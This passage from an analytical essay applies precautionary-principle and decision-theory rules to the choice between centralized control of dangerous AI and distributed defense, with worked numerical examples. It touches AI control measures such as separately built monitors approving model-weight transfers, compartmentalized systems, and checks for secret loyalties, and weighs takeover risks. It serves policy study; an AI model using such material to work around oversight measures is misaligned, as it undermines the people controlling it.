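Gardiner's other conditions don't fit the choice well either. People care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, and if both arrangements can end in ruin, neither guarantees an acceptable minimum. Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the conditions make a decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. The conditions therefore provide little guidance for harder cases.

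#### Regret instead of loss

Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each result with the best the decision-maker could have achieved. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
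|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if treated | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Loss if left alone | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to leave the lake alone, because the worst loss is then 12, compared with 17 if the lake is treated. Minimax regret favors treatment, because treating the lake can turn out at most 5 worse than the alternative, while leaving it alone can turn out 7 worse. Each rule has supporters who consider it the more faithful version of precaution.

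In the 20-site example, both rules favor distributed defense for any single year. The greatest possible regret is 100 points for choosing centralized control and 2 for choosing distributed defense. If a common cause could destroy everything under distributed defense, the greatest possible regret is 100 for both, so minimax regret can't break the tie.

#### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm version

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a more flexible rule, which is to take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of an enormous loss, and that politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

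He doesn't want officials to follow maximin everywhere, and in *Maximin* (2020) he calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general. A country that faced a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything it had on preventing the first few and have nothing left for a disaster that was slightly less terrible but 90% likely.

Officials should instead ask how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and how much they would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option could turn out as well as 10 or as badly as −5, and a second as well as 15 or as badly as −6. The first makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. If that difference hardly matters, the chance of 15 is a good reason to choose the second.

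This approach can still help when two arrangements have equally bad worst cases, because officials can compare everything else. They might find that a monopoly would delay new medicines, or that separate defenders would suffer more breaches. But they would then be choosing based on medicines and breaches, and the rule would not show which arrangement is less likely to end in ruin.

### Taleb's argument from ruin

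Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a narrower class of dangers. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some harm stays local, and some spreads through a whole system. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for local harm, because a miscalculation can do only limited damage.
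2. Harm that spreads can end in ruin, which is unrecoverable and almost certain in the end if society keeps taking even a tiny chance of it.
3. The cost of a harm depends on how long the destruction lasts as well as how great it is. Ruin lasts forever, so its cost is infinite.
4. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite cost is infinite. No finite benefit can outweigh it.
5. Society should therefore avoid anything that might cause ruin, whatever the price, unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

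On this view, doubts about a scientific model are a reason for more caution. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make the same argument about Covid in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They argue that a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill should get off the plane while that is still possible. For threats to a whole system, they want evidence of no harm before going ahead, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

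Taleb and Read's group also contrast bottom-up change with top-down design. In traditional plant breeding, many farmers make small changes in different places, and a harmful variety usually dies out where it started. When farmers over a large area plant one engineered crop, a single mistake can affect all of them. The Irish potato famine showed the danger of depending on a single variety. In the terms of the dismal theorem, many small, independent changes produce thin tails, while close connections produce fat ones.

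The contrast seems to favor distributed defense, since twenty separately run hospitals resemble the traditional farmers, unless all twenty rely on the same AI model. In that case a single flaw could affect them all, as one disease can affect a whole field of identical potatoes.

Taleb and colleagues' advice doesn't clearly favor centralized control or distributed defense. They recommend barriers that stop harm from spreading, and keeping a dangerous model in one secure building is such a barrier. But they distrust preventive measures that add something new, because these can create new dangers. They would usually rather remove the source of the threat. This is an argument against creating a powerful new agency to control dangerous AI systems, and a stronger argument for not building those systems.

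### When both arrangements can end in ruin

The infinite harm assigned to ruin in step 3 creates the same problem as Peters's growth rule, which scored every arrangement that could end in ruin at minus infinity. If the central authority has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing ruin and distributed defense has a chance of one in a billion, both have infinite expected harm, so the rule cannot rank them. The instruction to avoid ruin, whatever else must be given up, doesn't settle the choice either, because an official who rejects both must still live under some other arrangement, which could also end in ruin.

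Taleb and colleagues allow officials to treat some dangers as having practically zero probability. They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years. Neither AI arrangement has a comparable record. Taleb and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about whether a probability is zero is enough to produce an infinite result, so neither side can exempt its own arrangement from the precautionary rule by arguing that it is probably safe.

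Step 3 is doubtful in any case. If lasting forever made a harm infinite, permanently losing a single point a year would also be infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating only complete destruction as infinitely harmful, but humanity would not have lasted forever anyway. If it would otherwise have survived for a billion years, and each lost year counts as one point, ruin loses a billion points. The expected loss is then a million points for the authority's 0.1% chance and one point for the one-in-a-billion chance. The ranking is clear again, but a large enough finite benefit could now justify a risk of ruin, which Taleb and colleagues wanted to rule out.

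Some philosophers keep the absolute priority of avoiding ruin without using infinite values. They compare options by catastrophic harm first and consider other harms only to break ties. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, use such a model to study how to divide resources among several catastrophic risks. The model would favor the arrangement with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin over the one with a 0.1% chance. But to use it, an official would need to know those probabilities, or at least which is larger, and would have to accept any amount of bounded harm for a tiny reduction in the chance of ruin. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that all such models face one of three problems, including paralysis and choices that go in circles.

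### Precaution on both sides

Supporters of distributed defense can make a precautionary case against centralized control. An authority with the only powerful AI systems might never give them up, and its leaders could use them to take over the government. Since no one can reliably estimate how likely this is, supporters of centralized control should have to show that it won't happen.

The precautionary argument against wide access is just as easy to make. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies if someone later discovers that the model can help design a deadly virus. No one can put a reliable probability on that discovery either, so supporters of wide access should have to show that it won't happen.

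Both arguments meet the standards of Rio and Wingspread. They also fit Taleb and colleagues' narrower rule, because each concerns serious, irreversible harm that spreads well beyond the people who made the decision. Yet a precaution against either danger can increase the other, because a government concentrates power if it confines dangerous models to one authority and makes misuse easier if it encourages wide access.

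#### Paralysis

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (Regulation, 2002), Sunstein accepts that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions of the precautionary principle. His main objection to the strongest versions is that they can forbid every option, including doing nothing. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates his argument with climate change. Continued greenhouse gas emissions could kill many people, so a strict rule requires cuts. But cuts could cause economic changes that harm many people, so the same rule forbids them.

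Taleb and colleagues answer that their rule applies only to systemic harm. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment doesn't cause everyone else to do the same, so precaution doesn't require people to stay at home. This is a good answer for most of life, where the dangers are local, but it doesn't help with a choice between two systemic dangers.

Precautionary rules also assume that leaving things alone is usually safer. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* disputes this, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch. It argues that existing knowledge may contain mistakes that could destroy civilization, and that people may need new inventions to correct them. The Black Death arose without genetic engineering and killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. For AI, the equivalent worry is that refusing to build defensive systems could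 leave everyone exposed to a natural pandemic.

Steel has a better reply to the charge of paralysis. He requires a precaution to be proportionate to the threat, as judged by two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also condemn it. *Efficiency* requires officials to choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

A rule that forbids anything that could cause an irreversible catastrophe can't justify an AI monopoly, because a monopoly could lead to permanent tyranny. Requiring good evidence of a danger, rather than mere possibility, would help only if the evidence were much stronger for one of the two dangers, AI-assisted weapons and centralized power, than for the other. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave roughly similar chances of catastrophe from each, so Steel's test would probably reject both a monopoly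 and unrestricted publication as precautions. It could still allow measures that reduce one danger without adding much to the other, such as protecting model weights from thieves or checking AI systems for secret loyalties.

Steel also argues from history that governments have more often acted too late than too early. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that many involved no regulation. In most of the others, the regulation was mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This supports early action on AI, but not necessarily a central authority, which would be much harder to remove than a label.

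#### Incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection, which *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains and disputes. Peterson considers a modest version of the principle: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, we should choose the one clearly less likely to do so, unless the danger is negligible. He shows that this conflicts with three other assumptions about rational choice. Two are standard, and the third is that when ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

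An official who accepts such trade-offs could consider two arrangements equally good because one has fewer breaches and the other has a lower chance of ruin. But Peterson's precautionary rule requires the official to prefer the one with the lower chance of ruin, which is inconsistent with considering them equally good.

Boyer-Kassem rejects the trade-off assumption because precaution is meant to treat some outcomes as too bad for ordinary benefits to offset. He adds that the proof requires a complete list of outcomes, whereas many people think precaution matters most when surprises are possible. Few people expected, for example, that the gases in refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. He also objects that Peterson's version considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Peterson defended his position in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem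 replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Boyer-Kassem seems right that the precautionary principle doesn't contradict itself. But Peterson's proof does show that an official must choose between giving ruin absolute priority and trading it off against ordinary harm. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory poses a similar choice.

### Reversible steps and the burden of proof

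Even when a precautionary rule doesn't settle the choice between centralized control and distributed defense, it can favor versions of each that people could later undo. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this to buying an option. Society gives something up now so that it can still prevent an irreversible harm after learning more about it.

Suppose a government doesn't know whether centralized control would leave it 10 points better off or 10 points worse off. If it can end the arrangement after a trial, it loses only 2 points when the result is bad. The reversible version is at least as good whatever happens, so the government can prefer it to a permanent one without knowing the probabilities. With even odds, permanent control averages 0 points and reversible control averages 4. The government should therefore be willing to give up as many as 4 points for a reliable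 way out, even if it is not risk-averse.

A developer that gives selected customers access to a model without publishing the weights can later widen access or cut off a customer who misuses the model. A law can limit a central authority to a fixed term, but the limit does little if the authority has the only AI systems that could enforce it. Other governments or institutions would need a practical way to shut the authority down.

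Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases build up while governments delay cutting emissions, and a rival may publish the weights of a dangerous model or gain a permanent lead while officials study the problem. So people who want to wait should have to justify it, just like people who want to act.

| Proposed step | What may be impossible to undo | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
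| Publish a model's weights | Copies spread beyond anyone's control | The developer must show that the model gives attackers little help, even after users remove its safeguards |
| Give one authority sole control | The authority refuses to give up power | The government must show that others could shut the authority down against its leaders' wishes |
| Wait | A rival does something irreversible in the meantime | Those who want to wait must show that they could still prevent this later |

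The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. Taleb and colleagues require near-certainty that a proposal is safe, which would be impossible to establish from experience because it would take thousands of years without a failure. Demanding it would block every new proposal and leave the existing arrangement in place, although nobody has shown that arrangement to be safe either.

A lower standard could still require useful evidence, and the two sides could share the burden. Opponents would have to offer some evidence of a serious threat, and supporters would have to provide the information needed to judge it. For example, a developer could let outside experts try to remove a model's safeguards before it publishes the weights. The governments behind a central project could hold a drill to see whether they can shut down its data centers without help from the people who run them.

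## Deciding when the yardsticks disagree

The yardsticks give different answers in the 20-site example, and recalculating won't change that. An official who still has to choose can check how much of the disagreement comes from the example's invented inputs, adopt a procedure for combining the yardsticks, or look for a third arrangement.

| Yardstick | Centralized control | Distributed defense | Better |
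|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 0.10 point | 0.20 point | Centralized |
| Standard deviation per year | 3.16 points | 0.13 point | Distributed |
| Aversion exponent γ | Better below 1.10 | Better above 1.10 | Depends on γ |
| Chance of ruin in a century | 9.5% | 0 | Distributed |
| Effect on yearly log growth, if ruin leaves nothing | −∞ | −0.0020 | Distributed |
| Worst loss in one year | 100 points | 2 points | Distributed |

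Neither arrangement *dominates* the other, meaning that neither is at least as good by every yardstick and better by at least one. The authority has no losses in 99.9% of years, while at least one site fails in 88% of years. But only the authority can lose more than 2 points in a year.

Distributed defense does better in four of the six rows, but the rows are not independent. The last three all depend on one assumption, that the authority can lose everything and the sites can't. Yardsticks that penalize spread also overlap. Rheinberger and Treich note that a mean-preserving spread always has the larger variance, and that people who dislike such spreads will also tend to favor a smaller maximum loss. A seventh row for expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years would also favor distributed defense, but it wouldn't add a new reason to choose it.

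### A common cause of ruin

Suppose the twenty sites share some software, and each year a flaw in it has a 0.02% chance of leading to the loss of everything. Ordinary breaches continue as before. The table shows how distributed defense does at this rate and others. Centralized control stays at 0.10 point of expected harm a year and a 9.5% chance of ruin in a century.

| Yearly chance of the common cause | Expected harm per year | Ruin in a century | Distributed defense is better if γ is above |
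|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.02% | 0.22 | 2.0% | 1.13 |
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 4.9% | 1.20 |
| 0.09% | 0.29 | 8.6% | 1.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.30 | 9.5% | Never |
| 0.2% | 0.40 | 18% | Never |

At 0.02%, maximin and log growth no longer distinguish between the arrangements, because both arrangements can now lose everything. Distributed defense still has only about a fifth of the authority's chance of ruin, so the choice is still between less expected harm and less risk of ruin.

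At 0.1% or more, distributed defense is at least as likely as centralized control to end in ruin and has higher expected harm, so centralized control dominates it. Supporters of distributed defense therefore need a reason to believe that a common cause of ruin is rarer than the failure of a central authority.

#### Do AI systems fail together?

AI developers face a similar question when they combine safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven methods of aligning AI and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses, so combining them gives less protection than it would if they failed independently.

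Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that different AI models make the same mistakes. They examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Twenty hospitals that each buy the best model they can find may therefore become more exposed to a common cause of failure, even if they buy from different companies.

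The same pattern appears in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had AI agents write the same missile-defense program many times, using different models and programming languages, then ran a million test cases on the 48 versions that passed an initial screening. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures had been independent. These shared failures often occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

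How correlated the models look also depends on how the analyst defines independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed some of the same data as Kim and colleagues. After they accounted for differences in question difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared. But when they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, those models also seemed almost unrelated. With no other models for comparison, the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions.

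The reason two defenders fail on the same day doesn't affect the loss distribution, but it does affect the remedy. If an attack is hard for every AI model to detect, every hospital that relies on one is exposed, even if the models have nothing else in common. Buying a different model helps only if similarity between the models is the problem.

Connections between AI systems can also spread mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. For example, a hospital's AI might dismiss a real intrusion because the AIs at nineteen other hospitals had already dismissed it.

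These studies are about wrong answers and faulty programs, so we can't use them to determine whether the common cause of ruin has a yearly chance of 0.02% or 0.2%. But they are good evidence against assuming that the chance is zero.

### When any actor can ruin everyone

Distributed defense can also end in ruin without a shared flaw if each actor can destroy everyone, as in Bostrom's world of easy bombs. Suppose each of 20 actors has a 0.02% chance every year of causing ruin, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one does is 0.4% a year and 33% over a century.

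Centralized control then wins on every yardstick except maximin and log growth, on which the two again tie. Its chance of ruin in a century is 9.5%, less than a third of the chance under distributed defense. If the ordinary breaches continue, its expected harm is 0.1 point a year, compared with 0.6 for distributed defense, and its standard deviation is 3.2 points, compared with 6.3.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, compounds yearly risks across any number of independent actors. If E actors each have a yearly chance P of ending civilization, the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P). This is about 175 years for the 20 actors, compared with 693 for the central authority. The two approaches are equally risky at five actors, because five chances of 0.02% add up to the authority's 0.1%. With fewer than five, distributed defense has the lower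 chance of ruin.

The result depends heavily on who counts as an actor. Sotos estimated how many people might one day be able to build a civilization-ending disease by counting scientists who had written at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing such a disease, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. But an attacker might also need expensive staff and equipment. If only 2,755 organizations could afford them, the median would rise to 251 years.

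Sotos counts only actors who could get past existing defenses, so better vaccines and air filters reduce E even if nobody loses access to the technology. Supporters of distributed defense hope to achieve this, but Sotos is less hopeful because he thinks defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology.

A few powerful actors can be a greater danger than many weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a series of steps, each of which an actor may fail. When there are many steps, the attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor, such as a government, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. An AI system that does most of the steps for its user therefore strengthens the case for central control. If many difficult steps remain, however, central control may give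 more capability to the kind of actor most likely to succeed.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Both cases above assume that somebody thought of the danger. An analyst can also overlook a common cause, or make a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability is

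P(ruin) = P(ruin if sound) × P(sound) + P(ruin if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle accelerator in New York, which put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make it about 0.3% likely that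 something was wrong. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the opposite. (The corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.)

In the 20-site example, distributed defense has no chance of ruin because we assume the sites fail independently and within limits. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this assumption is wrong, and that if it is, the yearly chance of ruin is 5%. The chance of ruin in the first year then rises from zero to 1% × 5% = 0.05%, half the authority's chance, and expected harm rises by 0.05 point.

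The argument is either right or wrong for the whole century, so the 1% chance that it is wrong should be counted only once. If it is wrong, ruin within the century is 99.4% likely, so the doubt adds about 1% × 99.4% ≈ 1% to the probability of ruin. Adding a fresh 0.05% every year would give 4.9%, which is too high. The chance that the argument is wrong also shrinks as time passes without a disaster, from 1% to about 0.4% after twenty years.

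The same doubt should apply to the central authority. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for its 0.1% failure rate is wrong, and the true rate would then be 5%, its chance of ruin in a century rises from 9.5% to 10.4%. The increase is about one percentage point for both arrangements, but it matters far more for distributed defense, which had seemed perfectly safe. Even so, distributed defense keeps a much lower chance of ruin unless the chance that the argument for it is wrong is close to 10%.

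One objection is that nobody can rule out every hidden danger, so this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two doubts cancel out. That answer doesn't help here, because there are specific ways for twenty AI-dependent sites to fail together and for a central authority to go wrong, and there is no reason to expect the two risks to be equal.

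### Four procedures for deciding

If the yardsticks still disagree after all these checks, an official needs a way to combine them. The case with a 0.02% common cause is a good test, because centralized control still has less expected harm (0.10 point a year against 0.22) and distributed defense still has less risk of ruin (2% a century against 9.5%).

#### A limit on ruin, then expected harm

The official could first rule out any arrangement whose probability of ruin exceeds a set limit, as regulators in other industries do, and then choose the remaining arrangement with the lowest expected harm.

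| Limit on ruin in a century | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% | Neither arrangement passes |
| 5% | Only distributed defense passes |
| 10% | Both pass, and centralized control has less expected harm |

This puts ruin first while still taking ordinary harm into account, and the public can see exactly how much risk the government has accepted. But an official who already knows the estimates can get any of the three results by choosing the limit. The government should therefore set the limit and the period before anyone produces the estimates. It also needs to say in advance what happens if no option meets the limit.

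A strict limit also requires great confidence in the argument that an arrangement meets it. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and that a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If there is even a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought that justifying such a low figure would take a substantial further argument. Similarly, suppose distributed defense must meet a limit of 0.01% a year, and the risk is 5% if the argument for independence is wrong. The chance that the argument is wrong must then be no higher than 0.2%.

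#### One weighted score

Alternatively, the official could add the yardsticks together, with a weight on each. Sunstein's version of cost-benefit analysis, which gives extra weight to catastrophic losses, works in a similar way. The simplest score is

expected harm + w × yearly chance of ruin

In the test case, distributed defense scores better if the weight w is above 150. This amounts to counting ruin as 250 points instead of 100, so the weight needs the same justification as the points assigned to ruin. If those points already include an aversion to catastrophe, the weight counts that aversion twice. Surveys won't justify the weight, since most of those that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed found no aversion to catastrophe.

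A weighted score always gives an answer, and a small change in the estimates changes it only slightly. The main danger is in how analysts put different units on a common scale. A popular method gives the best option on each yardstick 0 penalty points and the worst option 1, then places the others in between. With only our two arrangements and equal weights, each gets a total of 1. Adding a third option that nobody would choose can decide the result:

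| Third option | Centralized control | Distributed defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A careless authority with a 0.3% yearly chance of ruin | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Careless sites, where each breach does ten times the damage | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The careless authority stretches the scale for ruin, so the ordinary authority's 9.5% chance of ruin looks small. The careless sites do the same to the scale for expected harm, which makes the ordinary sites' 0.22 point look small too. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the scales in advance, for example by stating how many points of expected harm are as bad as a 1% chance of ruin.

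#### Good enough under many models

*Robust satisficing* means looking for an option that gives acceptable results under many assumptions, instead of the best result under one. It is useful when experts can describe several plausible models but can't agree on their probabilities. The table shows expected harm per year under four models.

| Model | Centralized control | Distributed defense |
|---|---|---|
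| The original example | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A 0.02% common cause ruins everything | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Each of 20 actors can ruin everyone | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The authority fails ten times as often | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If the official accepts any result up to 0.5 point, each arrangement passes under three models and fails under one. Minimizing the greatest regret breaks the tie. Centralized control could turn out up to 0.8 point worse than the alternative, and distributed defense only up to 0.5 point worse, so the official should choose distributed defense.

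Climate researchers used the regret rule on a much larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), building 100 models from parts of published ones. They averaged over uncertain quantities within each model but not across models, because there was no agreement on which model was right. Ranking policies by their greatest regret favored faster cuts in emissions. Maximin is another possibility, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that it is often too conservative.

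Whoever chooses the models has a lot of influence over the result. Suppose a supporter of centralized control adds a fifth model, identical to the third except that it has 25 dangerous actors instead of 20. Centralized control now passes under four of the five models, and distributed defense under three. The regret rule is less sensitive to near-copies, but one extreme model can decide its result. For example, if a model gave each of the 20 actors a 0.1% yearly chance of causing ruin, distributed defense could turn out 2.1 points worse, and the rule would favor centralized control. Letting each side propose models and challenge the other's would make such manipulation harder.

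The approach is most useful for finding measures that help whichever model is right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments favor capabilities valuable in many possible futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. It also recommends reviewing these choices whenever conditions reach a signpost agreed in advance. In the 20-site example, the signpost could be a single flaw that takes down more than five sites at once.

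#### Weighting the yardsticks by credence

An official may be unsure which yardstick is right, just as they may be unsure about a fact. They could then give each yardstick a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and take an average weighted by these credences.

Ord and colleagues do this with their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's one-in-a-billion estimate. The remaining 10% still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's. Even a reader who mostly rejects their argument should therefore take the danger much more seriously.

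This works because both methods produce a probability. Yardsticks use different units, so the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose an official has 90% credence in expected harm and 10% in an aversion exponent of 2. In the test case, squaring each loss before averaging gives centralized control a score of 10 and distributed defense 2.02. The weighted averages are then 1.09 and 0.40, so distributed defense wins. But if the official first divides the squared losses by 100, so that ruin counts as 100 on both yardsticks, the averages are 0.10 and 0.20, and centralized control wins. Neither scale is obviously right, yet the credence in the exponent of 2 needed to favor distributed defense is 1.5% on the first and 60% on the second.

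Yardsticks that assign infinite values cause even more trouble. In the original example, an official with a one-in-a-million credence in log growth would have to reject centralized control, because a millionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity.

Giving each yardstick votes in proportion to its credence avoids both problems, but it ignores how much better one option is than another. It is also easy to manipulate. Someone who wants distributed defense to win can list standard deviation, expected shortfall and worst loss as three separate yardsticks, although all three mostly express a dislike of large losses. The official should first assign a credence to that concern, then divide that credence among the three yardsticks.

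### Changing the arrangement

All four procedures take the two loss distributions as given, but it may be better to change them. Torges describes containment in nuclear forces, which keeps failures partial by limiting what any one point can reach and avoiding a shared vulnerability. A central AI authority could do something similar by dividing its most dangerous systems among separate compartments.

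Suppose there are ten compartments, each holding a tenth of what is at stake. Each has a 0.1% yearly chance of a failure that loses 10 points, from which society can recover. There is also a 0.01% yearly chance that a shared flaw makes all ten fail, which would be ruin.

| | Expected harm per year | Standard deviation per year | Ruin in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 0.10 | 3.16 | 9.5% |
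| 20 sites with a 0.02% common cause | 0.22 | 1.42 | 2.0% |
| Ten compartments | 0.11 | 1.41 | 1.0% |

Compared with the single authority, the compartments add only 0.01 point of expected harm a year and cut the chance of ruin by about nine-tenths. They also do better than the sites on all three measures, slightly on some and much better on others. But someone with an aversion exponent between about 1.2 and 2 would still choose the sites, where an ordinary failure does 0.1 point of harm instead of 10.

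Most of the improvement depends on a shared flaw being rare. If one director can open every compartment, or all ten run the same security software, the chance of losing everything could be as high as before, and the authority would have paid for ten compartments that add little protection. Dividing the systems may also weaken each guard. If each compartment is twice as likely to fail, expected harm rises to 0.21 point a year, almost as high as for the sites, although the chance of ruin stays at 1%.

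Separate checks can help even when they are only partly independent. After finding that AI-written programs often failed together, Ron and colleagues combined them in groups of three and used the majority answer. The average number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups had none. A central authority could require two of three separately built monitoring systems to approve any transfer of model weights. This would protect it against a mistake by one system, but not against an insider who could switch off all three.

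### Judging someone else's comparison

A reader can find the weak points of most published comparisons by asking a few questions:

1. Did the analysts choose the yardstick, the period and any limit on ruin before they knew the estimates?
2. Do they compare the two arrangements when people run both equally well, and at the same level of AI capability?
3. Why do they treat a failure as total or bounded?
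4. What could make all the defenders fail together? If the analysts say that failures are independent, what baseline did they use?
5. How many actors could cause ruin on their own, and how did the analysts count them?
6. How likely is the argument itself to be wrong, and did the analysts allow for this on both sides?
7. Does extinction get extra weight more than once?
8. Which input would reverse the ranking if it changed, and how good is the evidence for it?
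9. Would a mixed arrangement do better than both?
10. Has anyone tested the analysis? Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents, asking other people to repeat the calculation independently, and having a separate team argue that the danger is real.
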